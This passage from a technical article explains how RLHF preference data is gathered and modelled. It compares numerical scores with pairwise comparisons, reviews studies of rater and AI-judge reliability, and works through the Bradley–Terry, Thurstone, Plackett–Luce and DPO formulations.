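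Standardising can't correct for a rater whose scale is uneven. It also assumes that raters saw items of similar quality. If one person got mostly bad translations, standardising would make those translations look average. And it needs enough scores from each person to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. The students made about a thousand judgements in the scoring task, far more than a casual chatbot user would provide.

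Comparisons have no equivalent correction. Raters may differ in how readily they choose "no preference", and Kreutzer and colleagues think such habits can do more harm in comparisons because they can't be normalised away. A tie also doesn't show whether both translations were good or both were bad.

Machine translation researchers have moved from comparing translations to scoring them. In 2017, the organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, replaced rankings of several translations with scores from 0 to 100, which they standardised for each rater.

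Kreutzer and colleagues also report an agreement between raters of 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons, after dropping raters whose agreement with themselves was too low. The threshold was 0.49 for scores, which left eight of 16 raters, and 0.66 for comparisons, which left five of 14. Which format looks more reliable depends on the filter, because comparisons came out slightly ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32, when the researchers instead dropped the most disputed items and kept at least 70% of all items.

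### Which labels train a better reward model?

Developers care about agreement between raters mainly because they want to train a good reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one model on standardised scores, averaged across raters, and another on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. They used both models to predict rewards for 1,314 new translations, then compared the rewards with the amount of editing needed to turn each translation into a human one. Translations that need fewer edits should receive higher rewards, so a stronger negative correlation indicates a better model.

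| Source of the labels | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Simulated raters | −0.26 | −0.13 |

Scores did better, although both correlations are weak. Kreutzer and colleagues link this to the reliability of the human scores, but the results with simulated raters make that explanation doubtful. The researchers calculated the simulated labels from overlap with a human translation, so the labels contained no human inconsistency, and scores still did much better. The advantage probably comes mostly from the way the two models were trained or from the extra information in a score, which may be important when a reward model has only 400 pairs to learn from.

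In the last step, they trained the translation system against each reward model and measured the result in BLEU, a standard score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The system started at 27.0 and reached 28.1 with the reward model trained on scores and 27.8 with the one trained on comparisons. Both formats helped, and the 0.3-point difference between them was small compared with the roughly seven points that training on human translations could add.

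### Choosing the best and the worst

A rater gives more information in one round of best-worst scaling than in one pairwise comparison. The rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as the best of the four boiled-egg answers and C as the worst, this also implies that A beats B and D, and that B and D both beat C. The two choices settle five of the six pairs, all except B against D. After many such sets, a researcher can score each item by taking the share of times raters picked it as best and subtracting the share of times they picked it as worst.

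In 2017, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a rating scale by having raters judge how positive or negative words and short phrases were. Best-worst scaling gave more reliable results for the same total number of annotations. This is good evidence for relative judgement in a language task, but the items were much shorter than most chatbot answers.

### Do scores and comparisons give the same verdict?

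Two formats can be equally reliable and still favor different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 crowd workers scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements. They checked whether the answer with the higher score also won the comparison.

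The formats gave different results for 59.4% of the pairs. Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem, but most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other:

| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

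Only one pair in seven had opposite winners. Ties were more common in the scores (41% of pairs) than in the comparisons (31%), as one would expect when about 80% of the answers scored above 4 on a seven-point scale. Rounding may also have created some of the ties in the scores. In another part of the study, the researchers rounded the average of three scores to a whole number. If they did so here too, averages of 5.0 and 5.3 would have become equal.

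Even so, the two formats matched on only 40.6% of pairs. They would match on about 33% by chance if the scores were unrelated to the comparisons but each format kept its own share of ties and wins. Among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, about a third had opposite winners.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the format, because people also disagree when they all use the same one. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison group, giving half a point if only one of two labels was a tie. By that measure, a fourth rater agreed with the combined label of the other three 62.7% of the time. Counting ties in the same way, the agreement between scores and comparisons is 63.1%, so switching formats changed the verdict about as often as asking another person did. The two figures aren't strictly equivalent, because combining three people's judgements should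 remove some noise. Two combined labels should therefore agree with each other more often than one person's label agrees with a combined one. The format probably had some effect, but a much smaller one than 59.4% suggests.

Other parts of the study also suggest a real effect. In one example, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately penalised the denser one for its density and for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers together but still scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the separate scores on 58% of pairs. Both formats used the same scale, so switching from scores to choices can't explain the disagreement. Seeing the other answer may have changed what people paid attention to, as it did in Hsee and colleagues'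 programmer study, although ordinary disagreement would also produce some mismatches.

Judging by the scores, the pairs on which the formats disagreed were closer in quality. Thurstone's model predicts the most errors on such pairs, and a developer loses least by getting their order wrong.

### The format of the final test matters too

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and one on comparisons. To get enough labels, they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, as the rater. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. People judged the picked answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

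When people compared answers in pairs, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time on its own, 39.2% with the reward model trained on scores, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people scored each answer separately, the improvement over plain Alpaca was 5 percentage points with the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons. Each training format did better in the test that used the same format, although the difference was tiny when answers were scored separately.

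A developer who trains on comparisons and also evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate the improvement. The study isn't a fair test of which format gives better value, because the comparison data contained 46,500 labels and cost $600, while the score data contained 24,600 labels and cost $150. The extra comparison labels might explain part of the lead.

### AI judges

Language models now do much of this rating, and their mistakes differ from people's. Asking a model the same question twice is a poor test of its reliability, because developers can set it to give nearly the same rating every time. A better test is to change something that shouldn't affect the rating, such as the order in which the answers appear.

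Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if its preference changed. This happened for 47% of the pairs. The prompt told the model to choose one of the two answers, so these ties appear to have been caused by the order of the answers rather than their content. A developer who had asked only once would have recorded all of them as real preferences.

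The model's scores separated the answers no better. It gave most of them a 5 or a 6, and 57% of the pairs tied. Its scores and comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, which is close to the figure for people. In a smaller test, GPT-4's disagreed on 50%. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, and the judges that developers use in 2026 may have quite different rates.

Comparisons also require more questions than scores do with an AI judge. Scoring five answers to one prompt takes five questions, while comparing all ten pairs in both orders takes 20. Asking in both orders lets the developer see which preferences depend on the answers' position.

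### Choosing a format

Comparisons are the safer choice when many people each judge only a few items, because a developer can't then estimate how strict each person is. Kreutzer and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to use five-star ratings from an online shop's users to improve the translation of its product titles. Users gave 148,000 ratings to about 70,000 titles, roughly two per title, and training on them failed. The researchers suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Comparisons would have removed differences in strictness, but not errors made by careless users.

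When a small group of raters each judge hundreds of items, scores are at least competitive with preferences. The developer can standardise the scores, which also show whether both answers in a pair are bad. This is useful when the developer needs labels to decide whether an answer is fit to show to users.

Comparisons had their clearest advantage over scores in judgements of size and pitch, where people can easily see or hear a difference but struggle to put a number on it. Neither format is consistently less noisy for items such as taglines and translations, which have several qualities that raters weigh differently. For these items, clearer instructions may reduce the noise more than a change of format would.

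Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the errors. This works for chatbot answers to factual questions, but not for tone or style, where a developer can only measure agreement. Some researchers combine both kinds of judgement. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues had crowd workers rank images by the number of dots and also estimate the numbers. A developer who collects both labels for chatbot answers, as in *Command A*, can ask another rater about pairs where the scores and the preference conflict.

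## How do noisy comparisons become a numerical reward?

Comparisons produce results such as "A beat B", but the reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a number for every answer. Statisticians solved a similar problem long ago for sports and psychology experiments. Their methods use the raters' inconsistency to estimate how far apart two answers are. If A beats B in 55 of 100 trials, the two answers are probably close in quality, and if A wins 95 times, they are further apart.

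### Quality plus noise

In Thurstone's model, the rater picks whichever answer makes the stronger impression at that moment. The simplest version treats an impression as the answer's fixed quality $q$ plus an independent error from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

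$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The formula also works backwards. If A beats B in 73% of trials, then $z$ is about 0.61 and the two qualities differ by about 0.87.

A link function is a curve that turns a difference in quality or reward into a probability of winning. Thurstone's link function is the Gaussian curve $\Phi$.

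### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a slightly different curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929. Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength $\gamma$, and A beats B with probability $\gamma_A/(\gamma_A+\gamma_B)$. An answer of strength 3 therefore beats an answer of strength 1 three times out of four. If the reward $r$ is the logarithm of the strength, the formula becomes

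$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Under this model, the odds that A beats B are $e^{r_A-r_B}$ to 1, so adding two reward gaps multiplies the corresponding odds.

Suppose A beats B in 73% of trials, and B beats C in 73%. In both cases the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so if C gets a reward of 0, B gets about 1 and A about 2. Even if nobody has compared A with C, the model predicts odds of 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, so A should win about 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare their rewards to the Elo scale for chess players, where a reward gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

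Thurstone's model predicts 89% for A against C, so the two curves are hard to tell apart here. Thurstone's model becomes exactly the Bradley–Terry model if its errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general model of uncertain rewards, one that holds only under specific assumptions about how those rewards are distributed.

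The logistic curve is popular mainly because it is easy to work with. Fang and colleagues also mention a more principled reason. Among all models with the same average win rates, Bradley–Terry leaves the individual results as uncertain as possible. That makes Bradley–Terry a sensible default, but isn't evidence that people choose this way.

### Training the reward model

In a reward model, $r$ is a neural network $r_\theta(x,y)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and has adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which answer $y_w$ beat answer $y_l$, the loss is

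$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed result. It is small when the winner already has a much higher reward and large when the loser does. Training reduces the loss by moving the parameters a small step against its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\left(1-\sigma(\Delta)\right)\left(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

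Each step pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down. The strength of the push, $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, is the probability the model had assigned to the opposite result.

| Winner's reward minus loser's | Probability given to the actual result | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

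Suppose A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. If the model currently gives A a probability $p$ of winning, A's wins widen the gap with a total push of $73(1-p)$, and B's 27 wins narrow it with a total push of $27p$. The two balance when $p$ is 0.73, where the gap is about 1, so B's wins stop the gap from growing further.

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer always moves the two rewards closer together. Christiano and colleagues also changed the formula to account for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

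Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, tested whether this training recovers a rater's preferences when the model of the rater is correct. They simulated a rater who chose between numbers according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The strengths the rater assigned to the numbers formed a curve with two peaks. A small neural network trained on 32,768 random pairs reproduced the curve closely. They also prove that the ideal reward in this case is the logarithm of these strengths, plus an unknown constant. They consider it essentially an empirical question whether real raters behave like the simulated one.

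### From pairs to rankings

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, an answer's chance of being the next pick is its strength divided by the total strength of the remaining answers. For $K$ answers in the order $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_K$, the probability is

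$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{\ell=j}^{K} e^{r_\ell}}$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the strengths of A, B and C are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. A comes first with probability 7.4/11.1, or 67%, and B then beats C with probability 73%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of about 49%, and the reverse ranking about 2%.

The model also assumes that adding an answer never changes the odds between two others. Fang and colleagues mention a well-known objection, the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers about boiling eggs, and the developer adds a near-copy of the first. Plackett–Luce gives all three an equal chance of coming first, so the second answer's chance drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Real raters who liked the second answer would probably still pick it, and the first answer and its near-copy would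 share the other half. This could be a problem for language models, because their answers to the same prompt often resemble one another.

The $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in a ranking of $K$ answers are not independent pieces of evidence. Once a rater has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C. In separate comparisons, C would still have a 12% chance of beating A under the model. Rater error also makes the pairs dependent, because misreading A affects all $K-1$ pairs that include it.

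Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that under the Plackett–Luce model, comparisons between pairs with no answer in common are independent. A ranking of nine answers has 36 pairs, but a set in which no two pairs share an answer can contain at most four. They doubt that even those four comparisons are independent in practice when one person judges all the answers.

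To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gave six to 36 pairs, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Each answer could appear in up to eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text repeatedly.

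The researchers then kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\right)$$

The sum covers every pair in the ranking, with $y_w$ the higher-ranked answer. This stopped the overfitting, improved accuracy on new comparisons, and saved computation because the model had to process each answer only once. Lambert adds that without the averaging, prompts with more answers would dominate training because they produce more pairs. Averaging stops a ranking of nine answers from counting as 36 separate judgements, though the pairs are still not independent.

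### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the Bradley–Terry model to train the policy itself. It starts from the usual objective, including the drift penalty of strength $\beta$. For any reward $r$, the policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

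where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term would be very hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The loss for a comparison becomes

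$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

An answer's reward is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability under the policy has changed. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 means that the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. Because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, an increase of about 5% per word is enough to produce this change in a 200-word answer.

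DPO therefore assumes, as an ordinary reward model does, that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they don't, the error carries over to the policy that DPO trains.

### Comparisons don't set a zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt include their own unknown constant. Suppose the two answers about eggs get rewards of 7 and 6, and two poems written for another prompt get 3 and 2. We can't tell from the comparisons whether either egg answer is better than either poem, or whether any of the four is good.

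Developers often pick a zero point themselves. The InstructGPT team shifted the rewards so that example answers written by people averaged zero, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. Shifting all rewards by the same amount doesn't determine how rewards for one prompt compare with those for another, which depends on how the network happens to generalise.

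This usually doesn't matter for training the policy, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers the policy should favor. It does matter if a developer uses the reward model for something else, such as keeping only answers with a reward above 4. That cutoff could keep bad answers to one prompt and discard good answers to another.

### The spacing of rewards comes from errors

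In the worked example, the gap between A and B is 1 because B wins 27% of the time. If raters had picked A every time, the data would show that A is better but not by how much.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this in Lemma 3. Suppose a rater never errs and always prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and both to outcome 3. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The learner must choose between a safe action that always leads to outcome 2 and a risky one that leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability. The risky action is worth −0.25 on average under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, while the safe one is worth 0 under both. Further comparisons between these outcomes cannot show which action is better.

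The Bradley–Terry loss works badly for a rater who always prefers A to B. A reward gap of 3 between A and B gives a loss of 0.05, a gap of 5 gives 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. A bigger gap always lowers the loss, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

The best-fitting rewards for a set of answers are finite only if, for every way of splitting the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that has beaten an answer in the other. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) cites this condition from earlier work. An answer that has never lost breaks the condition, and its reward goes to infinity.

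Most answers in RLHF data appear in only one comparison or one ranking, so if each answer had its own separately fitted reward, the gaps between many rewards would grow without limit. The rewards stay finite because the network uses the same parameters for thousands of pairs. When raters make opposite choices on pairs that the network represents similarly, the effects on those parameters partly cancel. Developers also limit the growth directly. Christiano and colleagues penalised large parameters and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The gaps between rewards therefore depend on the network and the training settings as well as on the raters.

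With DPO, an unlimited gap lets the policy drift arbitrarily far from the starting model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Dumoulin and colleagues describe a variant called identity preference optimization, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one to make the penalty more effective when raters' preferences are deterministic.

Even when the reward gaps are finite, they measure differences in quality relative to the noise in raters' judgments. Suppose two answers differ in quality by 1 in Thurstone's model. If a rater's impression of each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer wins 76% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 1.2. If the raters are more careful and the standard deviation is 0.5, the better answer wins 92% of the time and the fitted gap roughly doubles to about 2.5, even though the answers are the same.

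A large gap in reward therefore means that raters choose consistently, not that the difference is important. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, and 99% of raters prefer the correct version, the fitted gap is 4.6. If only 73% of raters prefer a safe answer to one with a dangerous error, because the rest miss the error, the gap is only 1. A policy trained on these rewards would have a stronger incentive to avoid spelling mistakes than dangerous errors. This is one reason to ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer.

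Large gaps are also hard to measure. After 100 comparisons, a gap based on a 73% win rate has a standard error of about 0.2, while one based on a 99% win rate has a standard error of about 1. The curve is almost flat for lopsided pairs, so a few chance results can change the estimate a lot.

### When the choice of curve matters

A change in training usually makes some answers better and others worse. To weigh the gains against the losses, the developer needs to know how far apart the rewards are, which depends on the link function. The order of the rewards would be enough if the policy only had to pick the best answer from a list.

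Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. A cautious policy always gives B. A bolder one gives A 26% of the time and C otherwise. With B's reward set to 0, the two link functions lead to different decisions:

| | Logistic curve | Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 2.94 | 2.33 |
| Reward of C | −0.99 | −0.87 |
| Average reward of the bold policy | +0.03 | −0.04 |
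| Share of A needed to match the cautious policy | 25.3% | 27.1% |
| Predicted chance that A beats C | 98.1% | 98.8% |

The bold policy is better under the logistic curve and worse under the Gaussian one, even though both curves fit the observed win rates exactly. The developer could test which curve is right by comparing A and C directly, but the two predictions are so close that telling them apart would take roughly a thousand comparisons of that pair, even if the other two win rates were known exactly.

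Wang and colleagues state in Lemma 2 that when the link function is unknown, the best policy may be impossible to identify with any amount of data, even if the function can only be one of two curves. In their example, outcome 1 beats outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 in 80%, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 in 90.3%. The logistic curve fits these rates with rewards of about 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A second curve, a straight line that becomes less steep above a reward gap of 0.3, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

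A safe action again leads to outcome 2, and a risky one to either outcome 1 or outcome 3. Under the logistic curve, the risky action is better if its chance of outcome 1 is above about 62%. Under the second curve, the threshold is 60%, so at 61% the better action depends on the curve. The published proof instead gives outcome 1 a chance of 39% and outcome 3 a chance of 61%, which makes the safe action better under both curves. Wang and colleagues seem to have swapped the two figures, since the example works when they are reversed.

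In both examples the disagreement covers only about two percentage points, so a developer would rarely make a serious mistake by choosing the logistic curve over these alternatives. But the real curve could be further from logistic than these alternatives are, and the developer would have to estimate it from the same comparisons.

### Does the Bradley–Terry model fit real preferences?

The model can fail in two ways. The logistic curve might be the wrong shape, or it might be impossible to explain the comparisons with a single reward for each answer, whatever the curve.

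Yamasaki's method learns the shape of the curve from the data. It alternates between estimating the players' strengths with the curve held fixed and refitting the curve, which can take any shape that never slopes downwards. Yamasaki reports better predictions and rankings than the standard models on data from Premier League football, Major League Baseball and men's professional tennis. This is evidence against using a fixed logistic curve by default, but sports results may follow a different curve from people's judgements of chatbot answers.

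A flexible curve doesn't solve the second problem. Any model with a single reward per answer and an increasing curve implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. As Fang and colleagues explain, this assumption limits which preferences the model can represent. A full table of win rates for 100 answers has 4,950 independent entries, but Bradley–Terry has only 99 free parameters to fit them. It also can't represent circular preferences.

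In *Lecture 8*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the standard conditions for representing preferences as a single number hold in RLHF. Preferences change over time and with the wording of the question, have several dimensions, and can be circular for complex choices.

When preferences are circular, the fitted rewards depend on which pairs the developer collects. Suppose B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each 73% of the time. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer collects only the first two pairs, the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the model predicts that C beats A 88% of the time, although the true rate is 27%.

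*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) provides evidence that the selection of pairs matters in practice. It studies language models that predict the outcomes of events, and compares the ranking from Bradley–Terry training with the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average win rate against all the others. The two rankings would agree if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, but they differed in 107 of 153 conditions when most of the options came from the language model's own predictions. RLHF also draws most of its answers from the model being trained, so it could have a similar problem, although judging answers is a different task from predicting outcomes.

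*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) reports more favorable results for the Bradley–Terry model on comparisons made by AI judges. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to some of the comparisons and used them to predict the rest. After they removed part of the data, these predictions were no worse than predictions based on each pair's own win rate. Removing data also reduced the number of warning signs of a poor fit, so the favorable result applies to a selected set of comparisons.

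Developers usually check a reward model by how often it picks the answer that raters preferred. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT predicted the choices of raters they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time, and raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That is a strong result, but accuracy only tests the order of the rewards, because every increasing link function predicts the same winner. To test the spacing between rewards, a developer can group new comparisons by the predicted gap and check how often the answer with the higher reward wins. When the gap is 2, it should win about 88% of the time.

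## When is a comparison worth more than a score?

A comparison gives at most one bit of information and a score can give more, so comparisons are worth collecting only if lower noise or faster answers make up for the lost information. The trade-off is easiest to work out for two items.

### Two items

Suppose a rater's score for an item is its true quality plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. A rater who scores both A and B can estimate the gap in quality by subtracting one score from the other. Because the two errors are independent, this estimate has variance $2\sigma_c^2$.

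In a comparison, suppose the rater perceives the true gap $\delta$ plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and picks A if the result is positive. This is Thurstone's model, in which A wins with probability $p = \Phi(\delta/\sigma_o)$. A single comparison can't measure the gap, but the share of wins over many comparisons can. That share has a variance of $p(1-p)$ per comparison. To convert an error in the share into an error in the gap, we divide by the slope of the curve, which is $\varphi(\delta/\sigma_o)/\sigma_o$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The variance per comparison is therefore

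$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\varphi(\delta/\sigma_o)^2}\,\sigma_o^2$$

For two equally good items, $p$ is 0.5 and $\varphi(0)$ is 0.399, which gives about $1.57\sigma_o^2$.

A rater looks at two items to make one comparison or to give each item a score. For the same number of items viewed, comparisons estimate the gap between the two items more precisely if $1.57\sigma_o^2 < 2\sigma_c^2$, which means that the comparison noise $\sigma_o$ is below about 1.13 times the score noise $\sigma_c$. With both noise levels at 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.18 from 50 comparisons and 0.20 from 50 scores for each item.

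If the rater just scored both items privately and reported the order, $\sigma_o$ would be $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, or about $1.41\sigma_c$. The variance would then be $3.14\sigma_c^2$ per comparison, and a developer would need 57% more comparisons than pairs of scores to measure the gap equally well. So a comparison is worth more than a pair of scores only if comparing does something that private scoring doesn't, such as letting the rater notice a difference by seeing the items together.

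A comparison can also remove differences in strictness between raters. When different people score A and B, $\sigma_c$ includes these differences, which cancel when one person judges both. Suppose strictness and a rater's random error each have a standard deviation of 1. Two scores from different people then measure the gap between A and B with a variance of 4. If one rater privately scores both items and reports only their order, the variance is 3.14, so the comparison is more precise even if it doesn't make the items easier to judge. Recording both of that rater's scores is more precise still, with a variance of 2.

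All of these figures are for items of nearly equal quality. Comparisons measure large gaps much less well:

| True gap | Better item wins | Variance per comparison | Comparing beats scoring if $\sigma_o$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $1.57\sigma_o^2$ | $1.13\sigma_c$ |
| $\sigma_o$ | 84% | $2.3\sigma_o^2$ | $0.94\sigma_c$ |
| $2\sigma_o$ | 98% | $7.6\sigma_o^2$ | $0.51\sigma_c$ |
| $3\sigma_o$ | 99.9% | $69\sigma_o^2$ | $0.17\sigma_c$ |

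Lopsided pairs therefore provide little information about the size of a gap, but they do show the order, which may be all the developer needs. A comparison is more likely than two scores to get the order right from a single pair of views whenever $\sigma_o$ is below $1.41\sigma_c$, however large the gap.

### Adding labelling time

Developers pay for time as well as for judgements. If a comparison takes $t_o$ seconds and a score takes $t_c$, then for two nearly equal items and a fixed amount of labelling time, comparing wins if

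$$\sigma_o < 1.60\,\sigma_c\sqrt{\frac{t_c}{t_o}}$$

If a comparison takes twice as long as a score, the threshold is again $1.13\sigma_c$. Comparisons of long answers probably do take about twice as long, because most of the time is spent reading. If a comparison takes no longer than a score, the threshold rises to $1.60\sigma_c$, and comparisons are worth more even from a rater who privately scores both items. In the piano task of the crowdsourcing experiments, a comparison seems to have taken at most about 7 seconds and a score about 13. At those speeds, comparisons would be worth more than scores even if $\sigma_o$ were twice $\sigma_c$.

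### Many items

In Theorem 1 of their 2014 paper, Shah and colleagues extend the question to $d$ items and $n$ judgements, where a judgement is either one score or one comparison. They spread the scores evenly over the items and the comparisons evenly over all the pairs. They then ask how large the expected squared error per item is for the best possible method of estimation, in the worst case over all true qualities between $-B$ and $B$. For scores it is exactly

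$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, if $n$ is large enough, it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right)$$

Both errors are proportional to $d/n$, so collecting more data doesn't eventually make scores the better choice. In either format, twice as many items require twice as many judgements to keep the same error. Which format is better depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities $B$.

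The theorem is much less useful for finding the threshold. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed 1/4, the constants in front of $d\sigma_o^2/n$ are at best 0.0002 and 80. Even with these constants, $\sigma_o$ must be below about a ninth of $\sigma_c$ for the theorem to guarantee that comparisons do better, and more than 70 times $\sigma_c$ for it to guarantee that scores do better. With $B$ equal to $\sigma_o$, the constants are about 0.00002 and 10,000. Shah and colleagues (2015) leave the exact threshold to future work.

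In large samples, if many items are close in quality and raters compare all pairs equally often, the error per item is about $0.79\,d\sigma_o^2/n$. For the same number of judgements, comparisons are then more accurate than scores if $\sigma_o$ is below $1.13\sigma_c$. Each comparison requires looking at two items, so for the same number of items viewed, the threshold falls to about $0.80\sigma_c$. This is lower than in the two-item case, where the error of a gap estimated from scores includes the errors of both items. With many items, comparisons with the others already fix the position of an item B quite well, so comparing an item A with B measures A with a variance of $1.57\sigma_o^2$, while a single score measures it with a variance of $\sigma_c^2$. A developer with hundreds of answers therefore needs comparisons to reduce noise by more than the two-item calculation suggests.

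### What happened with real data

Shah and colleagues obtained their pooled estimates for spelling mistakes, distances and piano notes by fitting these two models to the answers of five randomly chosen workers in each format. They repeated this 100 times and rescaled each set of estimates to run from −1 to 1.

Comparisons had clearly lower squared error than scores only for distances. They also ordered more pairs correctly, about 64% versus 56% for spelling mistakes and 76% versus 65% for piano notes.

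This is weak support for the 2014 paper's conclusion that comparisons give better estimates when their noise is low enough. If the true values were evenly spread between −1 and 1, guessing 0 for every item would give a squared error of about 0.4, and only the distance comparisons, with an error of 0.168, did much better. Five workers were probably too few for either format. The result for distances is also hard to reconcile with the revised error rates. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the theory needs tighter constants to handle these tasks.

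The case for comparisons is stronger after accounting for time. For spelling mistakes, comparisons and scores had nearly equal squared errors, but comparisons took 40% less labour.

### Coarse ratings

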